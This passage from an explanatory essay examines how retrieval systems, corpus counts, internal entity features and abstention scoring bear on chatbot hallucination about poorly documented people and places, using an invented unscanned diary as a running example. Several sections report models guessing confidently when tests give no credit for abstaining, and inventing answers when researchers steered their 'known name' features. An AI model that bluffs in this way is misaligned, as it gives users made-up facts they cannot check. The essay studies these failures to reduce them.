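The system also checks each sentence that the model writes. The small program breaks the sentence into claims that link two entities, such as "*Beowulf & Grendel* – directed by – Sturla Gunnarsson". For each claim, cooc(*h*, *t*) is the number of times the two entities *h* and *t* appear within 1,000 tokens of each other. The system retrieves again if

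min cooc(*h*, *t*) < 1

A single pair with a count of zero is therefore enough. The count ignores the relation between the entities because writers can express it in many ways ("employed by", "worked at"), while names vary less.

One test question asked for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. Without retrieval, the model named the wrong director and invented a mother for him. With QuCo-RAG, the film's low count triggered a search, and the model correctly named Xawery Żuławski. It next gave his mother as "Anna Żuławski". Those two names never appear together in the corpus, so the system searched for "Xawery Żuławski mother", and the model found the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek. Including the invented name in the search could have led to the wrong documents.

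### How Infini-gram counts strings in 4 trillion tokens

Reading through 4 trillion tokens for every name would take far too long, so QuCo-RAG uses a search engine that Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Infini-gram*. The engine is based on a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the text "to be or not to be", the list has six entries, one for each word.

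| Row | Starts at word | Text from that word to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | be |
| 2 | 2 | be or not to be |
| 3 | 4 | not to be |
| 4 | 3 | or not to be |
| 5 | 5 | to be |
| 6 | 1 | to be or not to be |

Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. "To be" takes up rows 5 and 6, so it occurs twice. The engine only has to find the first and last rows that begin with the phrase, which it does by repeatedly halving the part of the list where each could be. With 4 trillion entries, finding each row takes about 42 halvings.

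The index stores the positions, not the text in the last column. Each token takes two bytes and its position takes five, so 4 trillion tokens need about 28 terabytes of disk space. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, counting a phrase took less than 20 milliseconds on average, regardless of its length.

To count a pair of names, the engine finds where each one occurs and checks the distance between them. If a term has more than 50,000 matches, the engine examines only a random sample of 50,000 documents, according to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the documentation for its public service. This can produce a count of zero for terms that do occur together, as in the documentation's example, "birds AND oil".

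The shortcut is especially a problem for little-known people in well-known places. Suppose 900,000 documents mention a city and three of those mention a certain resident. A sample of 50,000 has an 84% chance of missing all three. Raising the sample to the maximum of 500,000 would reduce that chance to 9%.

### Tests on open and closed models

Min and colleagues tested QuCo-RAG on 1,000 questions from each of two standard test sets, 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA. Most of the questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the answer key. The alternatives included answering without retrieval, retrieving once, retrieving after every sentence and, for most models, several methods based on the model's internal signals.

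| Model | 2Wiki, best alternative | 2Wiki, QuCo-RAG | HotpotQA, best alternative | HotpotQA, QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 25.3 | 32.7 | 29.7 | 35.3 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 29.7 | 41.7 | 29.7 | 35.0 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 37.4 | 46.8 | 30.8 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 35.9 | 50.0 | 38.6 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.5 | 38.4 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5-chat | 51.0 | 59.7 | 42.9 | 48.4 |

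OLMo-2's developers published its training corpus, so the counts come from the text the model learned from. On this model, QuCo-RAG beat the best alternative by 5 to 12 percentage points.

The counts may not explain all of QuCo-RAG's advantage, because it also searches for different text than the alternatives do. The fairest comparison uses a version that checked only the names in the question. With OLMo-2 7B, this version retrieved for about three quarters of the 2Wiki questions and scored 27.6%, while a system that always retrieved, using the same search text, scored 23.7%. Skipping retrieval when the names were common therefore seems to have helped. Adding the check on pairs raised the score by another 5.1 points, but Min and colleagues did not compare it with retrieving equally often at random.

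The exact threshold for names hardly mattered. With OLMo-2 7B, accuracy stayed between 32.2% and 32.7% for thresholds from 1,000 to 10 million, probably because the check on pairs made up for most differences.

The developers of the other four models in the table have not disclosed their training data, so Min and colleagues used OLMo-2's corpus as a proxy. This is reasonable because Kandpal and colleagues found that large corpora mostly share the same strengths and gaps. GPT-5-chat gained 8.7 points on 2Wiki and 5.5 on HotpotQA over the best alternative. The gains were only 3.2 and 4.0 points on a more lenient score that gives partial credit for matching words. Some of the improvement may therefore come from phrasing answers more like the answer key rather than from getting more facts right.

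A proxy can be wrong about an individual fact even if it is right on average. If a developer has scanned its own books, the proxy may give a count of zero for a name that appears many times in the model's training data. A proxy also contains nothing written after its collection date. Newer indexes can reduce that problem. Infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*, which documents a related search engine, uses a 2025 Common Crawl index in its example.

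### What zero and positive counts show

A positive count is weak evidence that a claim is true, because two names can appear together for many reasons. An actor and a director may share a page because they attended the same festival, even if they never made a film together. The name of something that doesn't exist can also be in the corpus, as the names of many of the non-existent software packages in *HALoGEN* were.

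Min and colleagues measured how many false claims their check on pairs missed. They took 200 wrong answers from each test set and had a language model mark the hallucinated sentences.

| | HotpotQA | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences | 183 | 202 |
| Flagged by a zero count | 95 (52%) | 95 (47%) |
| Missed | 88 (48%) | 107 (53%) |
| Missed because the names do co-occur but the relation is wrong | 60 | 63 |

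About half of the false sentences therefore passed the check. Min and colleagues say that a count of zero, by contrast, strongly indicates a risk of hallucination. That is plausible, but a count of zero is weaker evidence if true sentences often have one too, and Min and colleagues do not report how often they do. The next table shows this effect, assuming that half of a model's claims are false and that half of the false ones have a count of zero.

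| True claims with a count of zero | Chance a claim is false if its count is zero | Chance it is false if its count is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 34% |
| 25% | 67% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, a count of zero raises the chance that the claim is false from 50% to 91%, while a positive count lowers it only to 34%. In the last row, true and false claims are equally likely to have a count of zero, so the count doesn't help tell them apart.

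Min and colleagues also tried a stricter version that, when two names did occur together, searched for the whole claim as a single phrase, including the relation. It flagged 81% of the false sentences from HotpotQA and 77% of those from 2Wiki. Accuracy rose by 2.4 and 2.1 points, respectively, and retrieval became 39 to 51% more frequent. The higher detection rate alone doesn't show that the stricter check is better at telling false claims from true ones, since a check that flagged every sentence would catch all the false ones, and many true claims never appear in the corpus in exactly those words.

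### How well word-sequence counts predict hallucination

Even everyday phrases are often missing from a large corpus. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) searched RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens, for short token sequences from test questions. For questions from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, 21% of four-token sequences and 44% of five-token sequences never appeared in the corpus. One missing phrase was "asked king to send him".

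The researchers mainly wanted to know whether such counts can predict hallucination. Two small models trained on RedPajama answered questions from three test sets. The researchers then counted how often RedPajama contained sequences of one to five tokens from the questions, shorter sequences from the answers, and key phrases chosen by GPT-4o.

Each signal's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, counts from the question scored only about 0.6. The model's own probability for its answer was a better predictor on all three test sets.

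Counts could still help if they contain information that the probabilities lack. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to separate correct answers from hallucinations. There were equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the accuracy of a small decision tree for the larger model, with and without counts. The tree with counts also used the model's probability for the question.

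| Test set | Answer probability only | With counts added |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| CoQA (answers taken from a supplied passage) | 71.2% | 72.8% |
| NQ-Open | 58.8% | 72.7% |

The gains on TriviaQA and CoQA are tiny. On NQ-Open, the real advantage is closer to 9 points than the apparent 14, because a single cut-off on the model's probability was right 64.2% of the time there. The reported averages are also consistent with a test set of only about 33 questions, and results varied widely between runs. In a related tree, counts isolated 57 wrong answers on NQ-Open. In all the examples given, the model had written "Q:" instead of an answer, which is useful to catch but is not a confabulation.

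These results conflict with Min and colleagues' view that a model's internal signals are fundamentally unreliable. The probabilities were imperfect, but they predicted errors better than word counts did. One study counted sequences of words, which show that a phrasing is familiar, while the other counted how often two names appear together, which is closer to evidence that somebody has written about the fact. Nobody has compared counts of name pairs with the model's probabilities on the same answers, so it is unclear how much each would add to the other.

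### Missing names, variant spellings and different scripts

A count of zero can also mean that the search used an unusual form of the name. In the 2Wiki test, 180 of the 1,000 questions had an average name count of zero in OLMo-2's corpus. Most of their subjects should be in the corpus, because the questions are based on Wikipedia, which is part of it. A likely reason for the zero counts is that the test uses forms of names that rarely appear in ordinary text. One example question refers to a film as "Hypocrite (Film)", which few writers would do.

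Names in other scripts make the problem worse. A hypothetical Japanese schoolgirl who kept a diary in 1945 might appear in English text as Fumi Tanabe or Tanabe Fumi, and in Japanese as 田辺ふみ or, in an older document, 田邊フミ. She might also have changed her surname when she married. Infini-gram treats each of these names as a separate string. A user can combine them in one search with "OR", but has to think of them all first. Searching for more variants also brings in more people who share the name, which can turn a correct zero into a misleading positive count.

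Software that tolerates small differences in wording solves only part of this. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a search engine that finds similar phrases in 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds, allowing extra or missing words and substitutes with similar meanings. This helps with paraphrases, but in the paper's illustration a search for "olympics gold medal" also matches "olympic silver medal". Gold and silver medallists are usually different people, so a positive count from such a search is even weaker evidence for a specific claim.

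### A question about an unscanned diary

Suppose the only copy of Fumi Tanabe's diary is in a drawer at her family's house, and someone asks a chatbot what she wrote about the air raids on Nagoya. The corpus contains "Nagoya" 900,000 times but never mentions her name. These figures are invented to illustrate what QuCo-RAG would do.

The average count for the names in the question is (0 + 900,000)/2, or 450,000, which is far above 1,000, so the system answers without retrieving anything. It would also skip retrieval for Sand's question about Saipan if the island's name appeared at least 2,000 times. Using the lowest count instead of the average would fix this. Min and colleagues tried that and found almost no difference in accuracy, but their questions were about subjects with Wikipedia articles.

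The model now writes that Tanabe worked in a Mitsubishi aircraft factory. "Fumi Tanabe" and "Mitsubishi" never appear together in the corpus, so the system rightly flags the sentence and searches Wikipedia for "Fumi Tanabe worked at". The search returns the three passages that best match those words, which may be about other people named Tanabe. The model then rewrites its sentence using those passages.

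The model might then say that it has no information about her, or it might borrow a detail from one of the passages. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found that leading models of the time often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the retrieved text did not contain the right one. Newer models may do better. QuCo-RAG has no step that makes a model abstain, although Min and colleagues suggest that future systems could use corpus counts for this.

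Now suppose Tanabe's granddaughter has the diary, which says that Tanabe spent one of the raids in a school cellar. She asks the chatbot whether this is true. The count for this claim is also zero, because Tanabe's name never appears in the corpus and so can't appear together with another name. Every claim about Tanabe, true or false, has a count of zero for the same reason. If the system treated a zero as evidence of falsehood, it would tell the granddaughter that the diary is probably wrong.

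A zero count is stronger evidence against a claim when the corpus contains more text about the person. Suppose that each true fact appears in 1% of the passages about someone, that false claims never appear, and that half of all claims are false.

| Passages about the person | Chance that a true fact appears in none of them | Chance that a claim with a count of zero is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
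| 10 | 90% | 53% |
| 100 | 37% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | More than 99.9% |

A count of zero is very strong evidence against a claim about someone with 1,000 passages, but it does not change the probability of a claim about Tanabe. Real facts vary far more than this in how often they are mentioned, since a person's occupation might be in most passages about them and the name of their school in hardly any.

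### What the confidence score should report

A score based on corpus counts should report how much text exists about the subject separately from how likely the answer is to be right. A single number would not distinguish a claim that the corpus gives reason to doubt from one that the corpus has too little text to check.

| Text about the person | Text with both names | What the system should report |
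|---|---|---|
| Plenty | Plenty | Relevant text exists, but someone must check that it supports the claim |
| Plenty | None | The claim is doubtful |
| None | None | The corpus cannot test the claim |

The last row does not mean that the model should be 50% confident in its own answer. The granddaughter read her claim in the diary, but the model had no text about Tanabe and could only guess. A guess about an arbitrary detail, such as the date of her first entry, will nearly always be wrong, so the model's confidence in it should be close to zero. A guess that she wrote in Japanese is probably right. Corpus counts can't distinguish these two guesses, but the model's own probabilities might if they are well calibrated.

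For the question about the air raids, the chatbot should reply that it found no text about the diary, that it doesn't know what Tanabe wrote, and that the diary may still exist on paper. *HALoGEN* similarly suggests that expressing uncertainty may work better than retrieval when the available documents don't contain the answer.

The system must also detect when retrieval has failed. Joren and colleagues had a language model judge whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer a question. The best model agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. When they combined these judgments with the answering model's confidence to decide when it should abstain, the share of its answers that were correct rose by 2 to 10%. Passages about other people named Tanabe should fail this test. But a passage about the diary of a different Fumi Tanabe might pass, because the test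 requires only that the text support a plausible answer and can be applied without the correct one.

Telling a model to abstain may not be enough in that situation. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models with passages in which the researchers had replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, and instructions to abstain did not reliably work.

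The score also has to be calibrated on questions like the ones it will be used for. In the 2Wiki test, OLMo-2 7B without retrieval correctly answered 12.8% of the questions with an average name count of zero. A developer who used those results might set the confidence for any such question at about 13%, which would be much too high for a detail in Tanabe's diary. Many of the zeros in the test probably came from unusual spellings of names the model had seen, and some 2Wiki questions only ask which of two films came out first. A score for undigitized subjects would need its own calibration questions, written from paper documents and kept offline.

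## Whether a model can tell that it does not know a name

Counting how often a name appears in a corpus requires an index of many terabytes. The model itself may contain a signal that is easier to obtain, if it processes familiar names differently from unfamiliar ones. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in Gemma 2, an open model, and used it to change whether the model answered or refused.

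### Features for known and unknown names

As a model reads a prompt, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which every layer of the network updates. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. Ferrando and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that learn to rewrite the list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

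Here *x* is the list of numbers, each *d* is a direction, called a feature, each *a* is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. Nearly all the *a* values are zero for any one token, so researchers can see which kinds of text activate a feature.

The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and tested the model on facts about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. To find features that respond to known names, they calculated

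separation score = share of known names that activate the feature − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature that is active on 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.8, the difference between the two rates. The researchers reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown names. They ranked each feature by its lowest score among the four types of name, to avoid picking one that worked only for films.

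The best "known" feature responded to Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", while the best "unknown" feature responded to the altered names Michael Joordan, *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine".

The labels depend on what the model could recall, so some "unknown" names were probably in its training text. A better test of names missing from that text used the titles of 283 songs released after the training data ended. The "unknown" features were active more often on these titles and the "known" features less often, although some of the titles may have appeared in older text.

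The misspelled "Michael Joordan" example suggests that a model might treat a well-documented historical person as unknown because a parish clerk spelled the name unusually.

### Switching the features on and off

To test whether the features affect refusals, Ferrando and colleagues gave the 2-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2 100 questions about unknown names. At the end of each name, they added a large multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations, then let the model continue.

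The unmodified model refused to answer some of the questions, and it refused almost all of them when the researchers increased the "unknown" feature. Increasing the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly. Altering the weights so that no layer could write to the "unknown" direction reduced them much more. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but invented an answer when the researchers increased the "known" feature.

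This is good evidence that the features help control refusals in this model. But the added amount was about twice the size of the model's own activations at that point, so the experiment doesn't show how much the features' ordinary variation affects refusals. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers found the features in the base model, which its developers had not yet trained to decline questions. Pretraining therefore seems to produce the recognition signal, and later training seems to connect it to refusal. That could explain why Claude Sonnet 4 declined so many more of Li's obscure questions than its predecessor did.

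The features also affect recall. In Gemma 2, parts of the later layers copy facts from the last token of a name to the position where the model generates its answer. Increasing the "unknown" feature reduced those parts' attention to the name, even when the name was familiar to the model. A weak recognition signal could therefore be one reason models fail to recall facts they have stored.

### How a half-familiar name can suppress a refusal

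Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude in 2025. According to Sify's *AI hallucinations are a lie*, one group of features blocks an answer and another allows it. The researchers asked Claude about an invented person, Michael Batkin. When they suppressed the "can't answer" features and activated the features for known names, Claude confidently made up an answer.

This suggests that a model could confabulate without any intervention when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model has no answer to the particular question. Li found that models recall the names of famous places much better than their founding years, so recognizing a name is a poor guide to whether a model can recall a date.

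An example from Kalai and colleagues may fit. They asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which he completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. GPT-4o named the right university but gave the wrong title and year. DeepSeek placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005 and Llama placed it at MIT in 2007, each with a different invented title. Kalai is a well-published computer scientist, so the models had probably seen his name many times. But nobody examined the models' features while they answered, so the cause could have been something else.

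The Gemma experiments provide little evidence about such cases, because Ferrando and colleagues discarded the half-familiar names, meaning those for which the model got exactly one fact right. They also did not test names shared by several people. Many parishes had more than one Patrick Kelly, and a model may treat the name as familiar because of all the other Patrick Kellys online.

Knowing a little can make it harder for a model to abstain. A model that knows some Māori has to assess each question in Māori separately, whereas one that knows none can decline them all.

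### Whether stated confidence falls on rare names

A model may have a useful internal signal but fail to express it. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2, "Are you sure you know" a particular player, film, city or song, and told it to answer yes or no. Even for unknown names, the model gave "yes" a higher probability than "no". Increasing the "known" feature made it favor "yes" slightly more, so the signal had some influence on the answer, but not enough to make it reliable.

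The researchers also looked for a feature that predicts errors when the model does answer. The best one in a chat version of Gemma distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is useful but leaves many confident errors undetected. In ordinary text, the feature was active on phrases about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

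None of this measures whether confidence falls as quickly as accuracy when names become rarer. One could test this by grouping questions by the number of relevant documents and comparing confidence with accuracy in each group, as in this invented example.

| Relevant documents | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | 90% | 92% | 2 points |
| 10 to 1,000 | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
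| Fewer than 10 | 20% | 55% | 35 points |

If 90% of the questions came from the first group, the model would seem well calibrated overall. In Li's results, GPT-4.1 hardly ever declined even the hardest questions, which suggests that some older models behaved like this. But a model can answer a question and still state low confidence in its answer.

### Asking the same question several times

Another way to estimate confidence is to ask a question repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. This works with closed models because it doesn't require access to their features or probabilities. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which inconsistent answers helped detect hallucinations. The three different dates that DeepSeek gave for Kalai's birthday would be an obvious warning.

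The program first has to group answers that mean the same thing, such as "3 July" and "July 3rd". It can then measure disagreement with semantic entropy:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

Here *p*₁ is the share of answers in the first group, *p*₂ the share in the second, and so on. Suppose a program asks ten times when a village school opened.

| Answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
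| All ten give 1871 | 0 |
| Seven give 1871 and three give 1874 | 0.88 |
| Ten different years | 3.32 |

Comparing repeated answers works best when a model's guesses vary. If it chooses evenly among 365 dates, the chance that three answers all match is about 1 in 133,000. But if a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, five answers will all agree on it 59% of the time. Such repeated errors are likely when a common association displaces a rare one.

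When Sand asked about the diary, Gemini and ChatGPT both placed Setsuko in the battle of Saipan, so even agreement between different companies' models would have supported a false claim. The invented quotations, however, would probably have changed from one attempt to the next. A program that compared individual claims would do better than one that compared whole answers, but it could still miss the mistake about where she was.

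At a temperature of zero, a program always chooses the likeliest token and gives nearly identical answers every time, so their agreement doesn't show how certain the model is. In the study of local law, comparing repeated answers was a good way to detect errors overall, but that result was for places with plenty of published law.

### The expected score of a guess

Even a model with a reliable measure of confidence may not use it to abstain. If a test gives no credit for "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues therefore blame such tests for training models to guess. Looking up documents first doesn't remove the incentive, because a model that finds nothing useful still gains by guessing.

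Under their proposed rule, an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence threshold stated in the question, and abstaining costs nothing. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score of its answer is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. The table gives the expected score for a model that is 30% confident.

| Threshold | Deduction for an error | Expected score at 30% confidence | Better choice |
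|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.30 | Guess |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.07 | Guess |
| 50% | 1 | −0.40 | Abstain |
| 75% | 3 | −1.80 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −6.00 | Abstain |

(The paper gives a deduction of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Earlier versions of the American SAT and several Indian entrance exams have used similar deductions. Kalai and colleagues want developers to add these deductions to mainstream tests, such as the programming test SWE-bench, instead of creating more specialist tests of hallucination. Otherwise, a developer might accept a poor score on a specialist test to keep a high one on the tests that attract more attention.

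Stating the threshold also makes the comparison between models fairer. If models aren't told how heavily errors are penalized, one may answer too cautiously for that test and another too boldly. When the threshold is stated, a model can answer a question at a threshold of 25% and abstain from the same question at 75%. Testers can check whether it does this without asking it to state its confidence as an exact percentage.

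The argument about incentives is sound, but it does not show how much they contribute to confabulation. To measure this, someone would have to train two copies of the same model, one with deductions for errors and one without, and compare them on rare names. Deductions also do not help when the grader marks a plausible bluff as correct, which may happen in several popular tests that use a language model as the grader.

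### Results on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a test from the company Artificial Analysis, does penalize errors. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the same deduction as a confidence threshold of 50%.

When the test launched in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Scores have since risen a lot. The current version, released in October 2026, leaves out the questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon scores highest on it, with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46 (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*).

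Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon but also guesses much more often. The table shows approximate results per 100 questions, calculated from the published scores and rates. The last three columns show what the same answers would score with different deductions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | No deduction | Deduct 1 | Deduct 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
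| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 68 | 46 | 2 |

Fable scores higher than Carbon on an ordinary exam, but lower whenever the deduction is more than about half a point. Fable might abstain more often if the question stated a high threshold, so the last column may not predict its score on such a test.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate. Among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly rather than partially or not at all. In 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the rate was 38 percentage points lower for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the current version of the test, the rate is 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini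 4 Argon. Developers can therefore greatly reduce guessing within about a year, at least on questions like these.

A newer model can guess more often than its predecessor. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but also had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). For every 100 questions, it got about 1.8 more right and 1.8 more wrong, so the overall score stayed the same.

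The hallucination rate can be misleading by itself. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong and abstains on 30. Its rate is 25%, because it answered 10 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the 30, its rate rises to 50%, although it makes no more errors than before. A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. In an earlier set of results, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only 1 billion parameters.

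Mainstream scoring shows some sign of changing in the way Kalai and colleagues proposed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in the company's overall index of models.

But AA-Omniscience is weak evidence about undigitized subjects. Its questions come from authoritative academic and industry sources and cover economically valuable topics. A model that correctly abstains on an obscure point of software engineering might still invent the contents of a schoolgirl's undigitized diary.

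### Who gets fewer answers

A model that abstains whenever its confidence is low will abstain most often about people and places with little text about them. As an invented example, suppose someone asks a perfectly calibrated model 1,000 questions about each of two towns.

| Model's confidence | Questions about a well-documented town | Questions about a poorly documented town |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 700 | 100 |
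| 60% | 200 | 200 |
| 30% | 100 | 700 |

The next table compares a model that always answers with one that abstains below 50%.

| Town and policy | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well documented, always answers | 780 | 220 | 0 |
| Well documented, abstains below 50% | 750 | 150 | 100 |
| Poorly documented, always answers | 420 | 580 | 0 |
| Poorly documented, abstains below 50% | 210 | 90 | 700 |

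With abstention, people asking about the first town lose 30 of their 780 right answers and avoid 70 wrong ones. People asking about the second town lose half of their right answers and avoid 490 wrong ones, but the chatbot then answers less than a third of their questions.

Abstention can also hide the gap, because a company could report a low error rate for both towns while giving one of them far less help. Publishing the rates of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each community, instead of a single hallucination rate, would show the difference.

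### Whether the threshold should vary by subject

One response would be to let models guess more readily about poorly recorded subjects. Whether this helps depends on what people do with the answers. If a right answer is worth *v* and an error costs *c*, answering is better than abstaining when

*p* > *c*/(*c* + *v*)

If a right answer does as much good as an error does harm, the threshold is 50%. For a family historian deciding which parish to search first, a right answer may do three times as much good as an error does harm, so the threshold falls to 25%. For someone about to take a plant remedy, an error in the dose could do 99 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which raises the threshold to 99%.

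A lack of other sources can make a right answer more useful, because the person has fewer other ways to find it, which favours a lower threshold for answering. It can also make an error harder to notice, which favours a higher one. A historian who can inspect the register may want a guess, but somebody whose family records burned in 1922 may have no way to check one, and might add a false ancestor to a family tree that other people then copy.

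Errors can also harm people who never asked the question. Archivists spend time searching for invented documents, and false statements about a small community make up a larger share of the text about it than they would for a well-documented one. A threshold based only on the user's interests would leave out this harm.

A model's confidence may also need to be adjusted by subject. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence about London, but only 40% of the time when it reports the same confidence about Greenland. With a 50% threshold for both, the model would give many answers about Greenland that are more likely wrong than right. Correcting its confidence about Greenland to 40% before applying the threshold would hold both places to the same standard of accuracy. This requires separate calibration questions for each subject, which are hardest to write for places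 with few documents.

Kalai and colleagues say that matching penalties for wrong answers to the real harm would be ideal but impractical, because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They propose stating a confidence threshold in tests, but a chatbot could also let users choose one. A family historian might set it at 20% while looking for leads and at 90% before publishing a date. The company would then not have to decide how much error each community should accept, although many users would probably never change the default.

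A model can also give part of an answer. Kalai and colleagues mention that it could leave out doubtful details, ask a question, or give a less precise date, such as "sometime in autumn" for a birthday. Asked when Bridget Kelly was baptized, a chatbot could reply that it doesn't know, that Catholic registers in the west of Ireland often start only in the 1850s or 1860s, and that the National Library of Ireland has free images of the surviving ones. Many documents contain those general facts, so the chatbot can give them with much more confidence than it could give a date.
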